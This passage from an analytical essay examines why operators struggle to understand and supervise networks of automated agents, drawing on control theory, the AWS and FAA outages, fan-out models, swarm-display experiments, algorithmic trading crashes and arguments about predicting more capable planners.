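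They grant, however, that some fragilities come from hard trade-offs and not from oversight. Control theory has an exact example, which the engineer Hendrik Bode derived in the 1940s. Let S(ω) be the factor by which a feedback controller multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. For a broad class of stable systems,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where the controller damps disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two must balance. If a drone's autopilot halves the effect of gusts across some band of frequencies, it has to increase their effect at other frequencies, perhaps by 10 per cent across a band about seven times as wide. A designer can put the amplification at frequencies where gusts are rare but cannot get rid of it.

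Bode's result limits what a controller can do, not what an operator can understand. A pilot who knows which gusts her drones handle badly still understands them. The problem arises when nobody knows where the weakness is. Alderson and Doyle observe that networks often fail "cryptically and catastrophically", but they say little about the human side of the problem.

### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

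The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is more inclined to see such accidents as preventable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she argues that accidents result from inadequate control of a system, and that analysts are wrong to look for a chain of broken parts. A safe system has constraints, such as a minimum distance between two drones, and software, operators, managers and regulators all act as controllers that enforce them. Each controller needs feedback and a model of what it controls, and accidents often happen when that model becomes inaccurate.

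This can happen even when every part works. Investigators concluded that the Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because the jolt of its legs unfolding produced a signal that the software treated as touchdown, so it shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and engines worked as designed, but nobody had made sure that the software would ignore that early signal.

Leveson and her colleagues agree with Perrow that backup equipment adds complexity, but they argue that engineers can also make a system safe by simplifying it or removing the hazard. In their view, confused operators have usually been given feedback that does not suit their job, which is a design failure. But an analyst can find a safety constraint that was not enforced behind almost any accident after the fact, so Hopkins's complaint about Perrow's account largely applies to Leveson's too. Her account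 is easier to defend when engineers use it to find hazards in advance.

The physicist James Crutchfield reached the opposite conclusion in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems* (2020), which argues that fragility is unavoidable and that the process that creates it also hides it. As connected components work together, their behaviour becomes correlated. This correlated behaviour may settle into a larger-scale pattern that other parts of the system come to depend on. The components are then no longer independent, so someone who understands each of them can still miss what they do together. This process repeats at the next level up, and people keep building regardless because they have limited understanding. Crutchfield's examples include portfolio insurance, a technique for limiting investors' losses that he says contributed to the stock market crash of October 1987.

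He also gives one of the few direct arguments that intelligence itself can make a group less predictable. Agents that anticipate one another keep changing their strategies in response to each other, and the group's behaviour oscillates or becomes chaotic. For example, two companies' planners might both send their drones to the emptier of two corridors, find it crowded and both send them back. Simpler planners that kept to fixed routes would not do this.

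Crutchfield's examples do not establish that hidden fragility is inevitable. He acknowledges that more structure implies more fragility only under certain technical conditions, and he supports the claim with a list of failures, without asking how many equally structured systems held up. He is also hopeful that fragility can be detected, because models and simulations can reveal some weaknesses beforehand. A system about to change its behaviour also tends to fluctuate more than usual, which an operator with the right instruments might notice.

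### An empty address record at Amazon

On the night of 19 October 2025, programs that relied on Amazon's cloud computing centres in northern Virginia began to fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* traces the failures to DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the directory that turns names into numerical addresses.

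Automated processes keep DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date. One, the Planner, regularly produces plans listing which machines should receive traffic. Three others, called Enactors, run independently in separate locations and apply the latest plan, so updates continue if one location is lost. That night, two Enactors interfered with each other.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor |
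|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied, and starts work | |
| 2 | Has to retry several updates and falls far behind | Applies a much newer plan to every address |
| 3 | Writes its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main regional address | Begins a clean-up that deletes very old plans |
| 4 | | Deletes the old plan, which is now the one in use |

The main address no longer pointed to any machines. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan, so the automation could not repair the damage.

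Engineers saw systems failing to connect from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Fifty minutes later they had traced the failures to DynamoDB's DNS records. By 1:15 a.m. they had repaired some of the internal tools they needed for the rest of the work, and by 2:25 a.m. they had restored all the records. AWS does not say when they worked out the sequence in the table.

Restoring DynamoDB set off a different failure. Amazon rents out virtual computers, and a manager program must keep renewing a "lease" on each physical server that runs them. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so the leases had been expiring all night. When the database returned, the manager tried to renew them all, but the attempts took so long that they timed out, and the manager put them back in the queue.

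As a hypothetical example, suppose the manager can complete 100 renewals a second and each attempt expires after 300 seconds. If it works on 20,000 at once, they all finish in 200 seconds. If it works on 40,000 at once, they would all need 400 seconds, so every one expires. Admitting 20,000 at a time would complete all 40,000 in the same 400 seconds.

The engineers had no established procedure for this collapse. They tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting the managers at 4:14 a.m., and all the leases were back by 5:28. Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing working machines from service because their network settings had not yet arrived. The engineers switched off part of that safeguard at 9:36. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., more than fourteen hours after it began.

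Even the fallback for customer support failed. Its designers had built it to bypass an account-checking system if that system did not respond properly. The system did respond, but with invalid answers, and customers could not open support cases for almost three hours.

AWS did not report reproducing the original fault. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would correct the fault and add protections before turning them back on. It also planned to limit how much capacity the health checks could remove and to add a new test of lease recovery.

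### A flood of messages in the air traffic network

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, US air traffic control centres began losing radar and communications intermittently. According to ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026), the FAA stopped all departures at 3:54 p.m. Eastern time, when about 3,500 flights were in the air, and lifted the order at 8:15 p.m. TechSpot's *Two routers that couldn't work together disrupted 18,000 US flights* (2026) reports that the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights.

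Officials soon knew that the network had overloaded, but a week after the outage they had not announced a root cause. On the evening of the outage, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old equipment but could not explain why it had failed on an otherwise normal day, according to NPR's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). The next day he blamed a faulty router, as Boggs reported in *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (2026). By 16 November, engineers in Florida were testing two routers from sites in Texas and Arkansas, according to Focal News' *FAA, L3Harris Test Two Routers from Texas and Arkansas* (2026).

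L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, published its explanation on 30 November, seventeen days after the outage. It attributed the outage to an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent replacement of a copper circuit with fibre. Together they set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that nobody had noticed the "design flaw" until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time".

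Sixty-eight similar devices had gone into the network without trouble, but that record offered limited reassurance. If each installation had carried a 4 per cent chance of causing a flood, there would still have been about a one in sixteen chance of installing all 68 without one.

The companies involved disagree about what went wrong. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the newly installed device, told Burke's publication that the device was not a router and had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it. Bedford cited a bad installation and a bad configuration as well as a design flaw.

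L3Harris did not report reproducing the flood. It said it had taken immediate measures, which it did not describe, to prevent another flood, and had asked a router manufacturer to modify its software. The government had already paused installation of the new devices on 17 November.

### Baffling without intelligence

Neither outage required an intelligent component. Amazon's Enactors followed simple rules, such as checking a plan's age once before starting. In the air traffic case, Werner (2026) wrote in *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* that AI did not appear to be to blame, and the maker of a new AI tool for the FAA denied any connection to the outage. So when operators cannot follow a network of intelligent machines, their confusion alone is not evidence that the machines' intelligence caused it.

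Engineers later explained each failure in a paragraph. Perrow could accept this, because his definition concerns what people can grasp immediately, and an explanation on the seventeenth day could not help controllers during a four-hour ground stop. He would also expect the repaired networks to fail again through some new combination of faults. Yet the emergency measures partly support his critics, because several loosened the coupling. Limiting the number of lease renewals gave Amazon's managers time to finish their work, and grounding aircraft gave the FAA time to recover its network, though it disrupted many flights.

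Hopkins's questions about management apply here too. Bedford told Congress that the FAA had experienced a similar outage years earlier, so an investigator would want to know what the agency learned from it.

The Amazon outage fits Alderson and Doyle's account closely. The independent Enactors, the clean-up, the health checks and the support centre's bypass were all meant to make the service more reliable, and Amazon's remedies add more protections. The air traffic case fits less well. Devices often retry a connection to cope with a poor line, so the flood of attempts may also have come from a safeguard, but L3Harris has not said why the attempts multiplied.

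Leveson would class both outages as failures to enforce a constraint. No Enactor should have been able to replace a newer plan with an older one, and no single site should have been able to flood a national network. The slow Enactor relied on an outdated check, which is an example of the mismatch she describes between a controller's model and the facts. Comparing the plans' ages again at the moment of writing would probably have prevented the error with little or no loss of speed. An alert that an old plan had just replaced a new one might also have saved the engineers much of their first fifty minutes. These possible fixes suggest that the design was at fault, though nobody has tested either one on that night's events.

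Crutchfield's argument is stronger for the air traffic network than for Amazon. In the air traffic network, engineers were connecting new devices to old circuits one at a time, and each success made the next installation look safe. Amazon's fault was hidden from the people running the service, but it depended on the order of events. Programmers have long known about such errors, and someone could have looked for this one with tools that search through every possible order in a small model of a program.

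Capability played only an indirect part in these failures. Amazon automated the management of its DNS records because a service that large has too many records, changing too often, for people to maintain by hand. That automation introduced the interactions that failed. The air traffic network confused its operators even though it still relied on technology from the 1980s.

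## Too many agents acting too fast for one operator

Amazon and the FAA each had teams of engineers to work on a single failure, but a fleet's operator may work alone and have more agents to supervise every year. A fleet of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could interact. Ten drones have 45 such pairs, and 200 drones, which one operation might fly under the FAA's proposed rule, have 19,900.

Most of these pairs never matter, because drones on opposite sides of a town don't affect each other's routes. If each drone has six others close enough to conflict with, the fleet of 200 has 600 pairs that could conflict, and that number grows no faster than the fleet. The planning software also settles nearly all conflicts by itself. The operator's load therefore depends less on the number of pairs than on how often she has to attend to a drone and for how long.

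### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it keeps working acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. Together they give the fan-out, the number of robots one person can run:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

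Suppose a drone can fly for nine minutes between requests for help, and each request takes the operator one minute. Her fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. She helps the first drone, then each of the other nine, and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

A more capable drone has a longer neglect time. If it can fly for 19 minutes without help, the operator's fan-out rises to 20. Her employer could let her use the spare time to study what her ten drones are doing, or could give her ten more. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, noted a trend towards using the free time to manage more robots. With twenty drones she is as busy as before and has half as much time for each.

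The formula works only if the drones need help one at a time. If each of ten drones needs help a tenth of the time, at random, then two or more need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. A storm is worse because it affects all the drones together. If all ten need help at the same moment, the last one waits nine minutes. In the fleet of twenty more capable drones, the last one waits 19. So the improvement that lets one person supervise more drones in ordinary conditions also lengthens the queue when a storm hits.

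Cummings and Mitchell's *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2008) adds vehicles' waiting time to the calculation. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue's course slides on that work, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (2009), list three kinds of wait, which occur while the operator works out and carries out a solution, while she is busy with other vehicles, and while she has yet to respond to a new situation. In the ten-drone example, adding two minutes of waiting to each one-minute interaction cuts the fan-out from 10 to 9/3 + 1 = 4.

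In a simulation of independent drones of one type, Cummings and Mitchell found that accounting for the time drones spend waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number one operator could control by up to 67 per cent. Lost situation awareness caused most of the delay, and it lowered capacity by 36 per cent even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions. An operator who has lost track of her fleet responds later to each drone, so more drones wait and she has less time to catch up. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more accurate model than those built on neglect time. Any such model still gives a planning figure for a given task, not a fixed human capacity.

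### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

A power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025 showed what happens when many vehicles send the same query at once. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

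Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights. The requests spiked, a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

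A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They keep up, with short waits, when 18 arrive each minute, but if 30 arrive, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait ten minutes. Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the waits, so outsiders can't tell whether a larger team would have coped.

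The staff had too many requests, but nothing in Waymo's account suggests that anyone found them hard to understand. Nearly all of them related to the same power outage across the district. Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That makes the cars more capable and reduces the staff's workload, so the backlog looks like a design failure. But it also removes some human checks that Waymo had once thought prudent, and the company has not said how that affects safety.

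Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Remote assistance that treats every car as a separate case would struggle with this, because a person who sees only through one car's cameras may give it a sensible instruction that it can't follow until someone moves the car in front.

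### What Ashby's law requires of an operator

Some people argue more generally that one person can never master a large network, because a controller has to be as complex as whatever it controls. They usually cite the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby used "variety" for the number of different states something can be in. Suppose 12 kinds of trouble can affect a drone, its operator has three commands, and any one command leads to a different result for each kind of trouble. She can't reduce the number of possible results below 12/3, or four. To get the same result every time, she would need 12 commands. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes, which is Ashby's law of requisite variety.

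The law applies to everything that responds to disturbances, not just the operator. If the autopilot handles gusts, the planner handles conflicting routes, and together they cover nine of the 12 kinds of disturbance, the operator needs responses for only the other three. The condition that one response to different disturbances gives different results often fails. Landing is a safe response to a low battery, a faulty sensor and a thunderstorm, so one command can cover many disturbances. Outcomes need to be distinguished only as finely as the goal requires. If the goal is that no two drones collide, a vast number of fleet arrangements count as the same good outcome.

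Ashby and Roger Conant went further in their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. They proved that the simplest of these always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses.

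A model in this sense can be very crude, because h may assign the same response to thousands of different states. A thermostat that only turns the heat on or off can qualify without representing the air in the room. The theorem also covers only the best and simplest regulators, whereas an operator only needs to be good enough, and it doesn't address whether the regulator can explain anything. So neither result shows that an operator must track every part. She does have to distinguish states that need different responses. This takes little information when one command suits the whole fleet, but a great deal when each of 200 drones needs its own.

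### Recognising and predicting a swarm

Experiments on robot swarms show how much detail people can do without. Each robot follows simple rules about its neighbours, and together these rules produce the swarm's overall movement. *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) tested whether people could recognise three such movements: gathering at a point, flocking in one direction and spreading out.

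In the first experiment, 72 people recruited online watched 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots. At least half the robots moved at random, as noise. Each correct answer raised the noise for the next video of that movement, and each wrong answer lowered it. On average, people could still answer correctly with up to 85 per cent of the robots moving at random, which left only about 300 taking part in the movement. Several participants said they had let their eyes go out of focus and waited for a pattern.

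That figure somewhat overstates participants' ability, since a lucky guess at a high noise level counted as recognition. Participants were also worse at recognising videos in which every robot moved at random than at recognising any of the real movements. This is a serious weakness for an operator, who may see a purpose in a swarm that is moving at random.

Walker then asked 26 people to watch a swarm of 256 robots for 30 seconds and draw on a touch screen the area they expected it to cover at the end. One display showed every robot. Another replaced the robots with a cross at the swarm's centre, an ellipse around the whole swarm and a smaller ellipse around the middle half of it. Two more showed only a few selected robots. The score was the overlap between the drawn and true areas, divided by the total area the two covered together.

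People scored 50.5 per cent when they saw every robot and 51.2 per cent with the ellipses, a difference well within chance. They scored about 46 per cent with the displays of selected robots. Each update took 768 numbers for the full display and 34 for the ellipses. The coarser ellipses didn't reduce accuracy on this task, although most participants still preferred to see all the robots. But even with complete information, people weren't good at prediction. For flocking, they averaged only 40 per cent across all displays, and 25 per cent when they made their predictions in the first half of the video.

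In a third experiment, 21 people steered a flocking swarm around obstacles to a goal. They reached the goal about as quickly with the ellipses as with the full display. But when Walker paused the task and asked which way the swarm was heading, they were less accurate with the ellipses, which do not show direction.

### One icon for 200 drones

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two displays for someone supervising four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group searched a city for the best site to move to, much as honeybees choose a nest. Drones that found a good site recruited others. The operator could encourage support for a site, tell a group to abandon it or, once 30 per cent of the group favoured it, order the move. One display showed all 800 drones. The other showed one icon for each group, divided into quarters for the four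 stages of the decision, and each quarter grew brighter as more drones entered that stage. Participants answered questions at each of Endsley's three levels while they worked.

| Questions about | Correct answers, every drone shown | Correct answers, one icon per group |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening now | 58.6% | 91.7% |
| What it means | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| What will happen next | 65.5% | 89.9% |
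| All questions | 65.3% | 89.9% |

This is a large improvement in comprehension with no change to the drones, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Roundtree and colleagues took the results from separate studies at two universities, with 28 people in each after exclusions, so the participants may have differed in ways other than the display they used. The questions were also about groups of drones, such as which one had majority support for a certain site. Nobody had to find a single drone that was behaving oddly, a task for which a display of every drone might have done better.

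Better understanding did not clearly lead to better decisions. The sites that participants helped to choose had an average value of 92 out of 100 with the icons and 90 with the full display, not a significant difference. The drones could choose fairly good sites by themselves, so the experiment left little room for an operator's better understanding to improve the results.

### Different agents and changing numbers

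Icons suit a swarm of similar agents, but an operator can't combine different kinds of agent so easily. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 12 students worked with an assistant that recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a task and with a system that kept a ship on its path. The students used either one agent at a time or two at once, and the total amount of work stayed the same.

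When the students used two agents at once instead of one, their average workload rose from 39.8 to 48.3 on a 100-point scale, and their self-rated situation awareness fell from 25.0 to 16.6 points. With two agents, awareness was lower when the agents were of different types (15.1) than when they were the same (18.2). With one agent at a time, type made no significant difference to awareness. The same number of agents can therefore be harder to follow if each needs its own mental model.

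In a second experiment with 22 students, the agents also showed reasons for their recommendations and warnings. Self-rated awareness rose, and so did the share of correct decisions, from about 75 to 82 per cent. The gain in accuracy is stronger evidence than the self-ratings, which are weak for the reasons given in earlier sections. But transparency may not explain the whole gain, because the more transparent version of the ship system also analysed abnormal readings for the students and so did more of the diagnosis. The experiment also used only two agents, so its results may not hold for 200.

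Fleets also change size while people supervise them, as drones land, fail or join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

When the swarm grew by two drones from one clip to the next, people tended to report the same or less workload than when it had stayed at the larger size. When it shrank by two, they tended to report the same or more, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. Larger changes mostly erased this effect on workload but began to affect accuracy, which fell after a jump of eight drones and rose after a drop of eight. Hunt and colleagues based these conclusions on patterns in the averages, and called the results for small changes modest.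 If the patterns hold, an operator's load depends on what she was just doing as well as on the size of her fleet, and the fan-out formula leaves out her recent activity. The task is also extreme, since real software would report a missing drone.

### One commander and about 100 robots

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In November 2021 one of its teams sent a swarm of ground vehicles and small drones through a mock town at Fort Campbell to search buildings and deal with simulated enemies. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concluded that one person can.

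The commander, who wore a virtual-reality headset and could not see the real robots, started stages of a prepared plan and issued "tactics", such as surveying a building. Software then chose suitable robots nearby. Oregon State University reported that Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play. On most of the main days the swarm had around 90 real robots, plus simulated ones. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm estimated workload every five seconds. Only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates counted as overload.

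Workload was hardest to manage when the summary was no longer enough. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose robots and had to pick each one by hand. On one occasion, picking a real drone instead of a simulated one could have endangered the safety crew. Another time, communication delays left the robots' positions on the display at least half a minute out of date. The commander said, "We were flying blind," but the team kept issuing orders.

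Adams and colleagues therefore showed that a person can command such a swarm without constant overload, but they did not test whether the commanders understood it well enough to explain or predict what the robots did. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and worked on it for four years. The headset had no eye tracker, so the algorithm used an average from a model for visual workload, which is probably the most important kind in this job.

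"One person" also leaves out the people who changed batteries, watched for hazards and ran the software that assigned robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account of an OFFSET swarm, describes a team with five roles. The commander set objectives and revised the plan but did not command the swarm directly. Separate people operated the swarm and looked after its health. Dividing the work this way lowers each person's load, but it may mean that no one understands the whole operation.

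### Events that end before anyone can react

Events can happen too fast for an operator even when she has only two drones to follow. Suppose two drones fly towards each other at 15 metres a second each and first detect each other when they are 90 metres apart, three seconds before they would collide. If the operator needs one second to notice, two to work out what is happening and one to give a command, she is too late. A better display might cut the total to two and a half seconds and let her act in time. If the drones first detect each other at 6 metres, she has a fifth of a second, which is about as long as a person takes to press a button when a light comes on, so no display would help even if she understood exactly what was happening.

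Financial markets have worked at such speeds for years. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as at least ten consecutive falls in price, totalling more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the equivalent rise. They found 18,520 such events and argued that trading programs interacting without people had produced a new kind of market behaviour. In 2012, Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon had offered a simpler explanation for many events of this type, attributing them to a kind of order that lets a single trader sweep rapidly through the available prices, and to the rules that allowed it. On either account, the price had finished moving before a person could have understood why.

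The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was slower overall but had a very fast phase. According to a report by the staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index at 2:32 p.m. The investor used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and then recovered.

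Nobody diagnosed the loop during those 14 seconds. The regulators' report came out nearly five months later, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. But people had used their understanding beforehand, when they wrote the rule that paused trading, and they used it again afterwards in a new rule. US exchanges now stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds. The designers of such a rule need to know that price moves can cause further moves in the same direction, but they don't need to predict which program will start them.

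An operator's understanding can still help when machines act quickly. Starting on 27 July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one. When trading with the software began on 1 August, incoming orders set off a disused function on the eighth server. According to the SEC, the firm made more than 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, and lost more than $460 million. Staff misdiagnosed the fault and removed the new software from the other seven servers, which then began to make the same error. No one could have stopped a particular trade, but there was plenty of time to stop the rest, and a correct diagnosis in the first five minutes would have saved most of the money.

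### Which limits a better summary can move

If an operator makes decisions about a whole group, a better summary lets her supervise more agents. The ellipses and the icons show this for hundreds of simulated robots. If she loses track of a swarm because the screen draws every member, the display is badly designed. Summaries also help when many requests have the same cause, such as a power cut.

Summaries do not help if 50 drones need 50 different decisions in the same minute. The company can then employ more operators, let the software decide or fly fewer drones. A summary also cannot give an operator more time during an event that lasts half a second. She may understand the event perfectly well and still be unable to intervene, so the fixed limit is on her control. For her to keep control, the designer has to give up some speed by slowing the system down or adding a pause.

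Operators can reach either of these limits even with simple agents, since a storm can make 50 simple drones need help at once. Greater capability brings operators closer to both limits when companies use it to give each person more agents or to let the agents act faster. The pilot whose ten drones become more reliable would understand them better if her employer did not give her more.

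## Decisions better than the operator's own, and behaviour that keeps changing

Suppose the pilot's employer improves only the planner, until it chooses better routes than she could, and she keeps the same ten drones, duties and screen. None of the causes discussed so far has changed, so if she now understands the fleet less, the planner's capability must be responsible. In practice, engineers probably also trained the better planner on data instead of writing its rules, and they will probably keep retraining it. Either change could reduce her understanding even if the planner got no better.

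### The stronger player's next move

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online AI reference work Arbital named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, uses chess to argue that capability alone makes a system harder to predict. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers were weaker players than the program, so in building it they gave up the ability to predict all its moves.

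This conclusion rules out predicting every move, but not predicting most of them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to predictions made without a machine's help. It therefore doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where most adults know the best move. If there is only one sensible route around a thunderstorm, a good planner will take it and the pilot will predict this, perhaps more easily than she could predict a bad planner's mistakes. She could also run a copy of the planner to forecast its choice. The argument concerns only what she can say beforehand, and a weaker player can often work out afterwards why a move was good.

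Surprising moves are harder to interpret when a program plays better than the person observing it. Arbital describes a hypothetical program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs. But a move she thought unlikely is probably better than she realised if Deep Blue makes it, and probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

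An operator often can't tell whether an odd decision is a fault or is better than the one she would have made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one route in 1,000 results from a fault and that faulty routes always look odd to her. If 1 per cent of sound routes also look odd, she finds one fault for about every 11 odd routes she checks. Now suppose the planner improves until 10 per cent of its sound routes are so clever that they look odd. She then has to check about 100 odd routes to find one fault. Faults are no more common, but she is worse at recognising them, purely because the planner is better than she is. A display of the planner's reasons might restore some of that ability by showing her which odd routes make sense.

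### Knowing the result without the steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued more encouragingly in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that greater capability can make the result easier to predict while the steps remain obscure. When a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. In chess, he can only guess the move he thinks is best, so he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he is more confident that Kasparov will win.

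To make this prediction, Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. He doesn't need to know where the journey starts, but he does need to know the goal and have good reason to expect his friend to be competent in these surroundings.

One reader replied that this wasn't strange, because every control system works this way. With a thermostat set to 20°C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are inside. The reader is right that prediction of this kind doesn't require intelligence. The thermostat example also shows why a supervisor can manage many machines without following their actions.

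Like summaries of traffic, a forecast that assumes the planner is competent is enough for some jobs and not for others. A pilot who has to keep drones away from a school playground needs to know the route as well as the result. The conditions that make the forecast reliable can also fail without warning. The planner's actual goal may be to deliver as many parcels per hour as possible, so it might keep postponing a distant customer's dinner while the pilot wrongly predicts that he will get it. Or the company may open a depot in a windier town, where the planner's record is a weaker guide to its performance. The forecast is least useful when the planner stops performing competently, which is when the pilot has to take over.

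### Policies without written rules

A drone's policy determines what it does in each situation. An engineer might write part of the policy as a rule, such as "if the wind exceeds 12 metres a second, return to base". A pilot who has read the rule can explain why the drone turned back. In a learned policy, a neural network combines the wind, the battery level and perhaps a hundred other readings with millions of stored numbers to produce an action. Training adjusted those numbers until the actions scored well. No line in the program sets a wind limit or any other condition for turning back.

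The pilot therefore has to infer a rule from what she has seen. Suppose drones have turned back all 30 times the wind passed 12 metres a second. She concludes that there is a wind limit, but the network is responding to how fast the battery drains. Strong wind usually makes it drain faster, so both explanations fit all 30 cases. She finds out that her rule is wrong when a drone with a new battery flies on through a wind of 14 metres a second.

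Endsley wrote in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that users form such models from experience and often get them wrong, and that even developers often don't know which features of a situation a learned system is using. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity and think large learned systems have both. A system is opaque in practice if it is understandable but has too many connections to examine, and opaque in principle if nobody is in a position to understand it. Better tools could reduce opacity in practice, so it need not be an inherent limit.

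This kind of opacity also does not depend on capability. A badly trained network is as hard to interpret as a well-trained one. The A320's modes followed rules that engineers had written down, yet some pilots misunderstood them.

### Updates and stale models

Even a pilot who has learned how the planner behaves may not be able to predict it accurately for long. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she can predict 90 per cent of its responses to unusual situations, and that each monthly update changes its response to a random tenth of them. If she learns nothing new, she will correctly predict about 81 per cent of its responses after one update, 66 per cent after three and 48 per cent after six.

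She will learn something, of course. Let c be the share of responses that each update changes, and l the share of her errors that she corrects before the next one. Her accuracy just before each update settles at

l / (l + c − lc).

If she corrects a third of her errors each month, this comes to 83 per cent. If the company switches to weekly updates of the same size, leaving her time to correct only a twelfth of her errors between them, it falls to 48 per cent. She may not notice the decline, because her errors concern unusual situations and most days are ordinary. Endsley points out that users may not even know that a system has changed.

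An update damages the operator's mental model of the planner equally whether it makes the planner better or worse, and an excellent planner that nobody altered would not damage it at all. The damage depends on how fast the planner changes compared with how fast she learns, and the company has some control over both. It can release updates less often, though customers then wait longer for improvements. It can also tell her what has changed, which doesn't reduce the fleet's performance. This is harder with a system that learns continuously, because there is no new version to describe. Wood and Rebera warn that when engineers retrain a system every few weeks or months, they may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

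### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. In a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, identified concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength. The deeper layers may use human concepts less, or they may store them in a form that is harder to detect.

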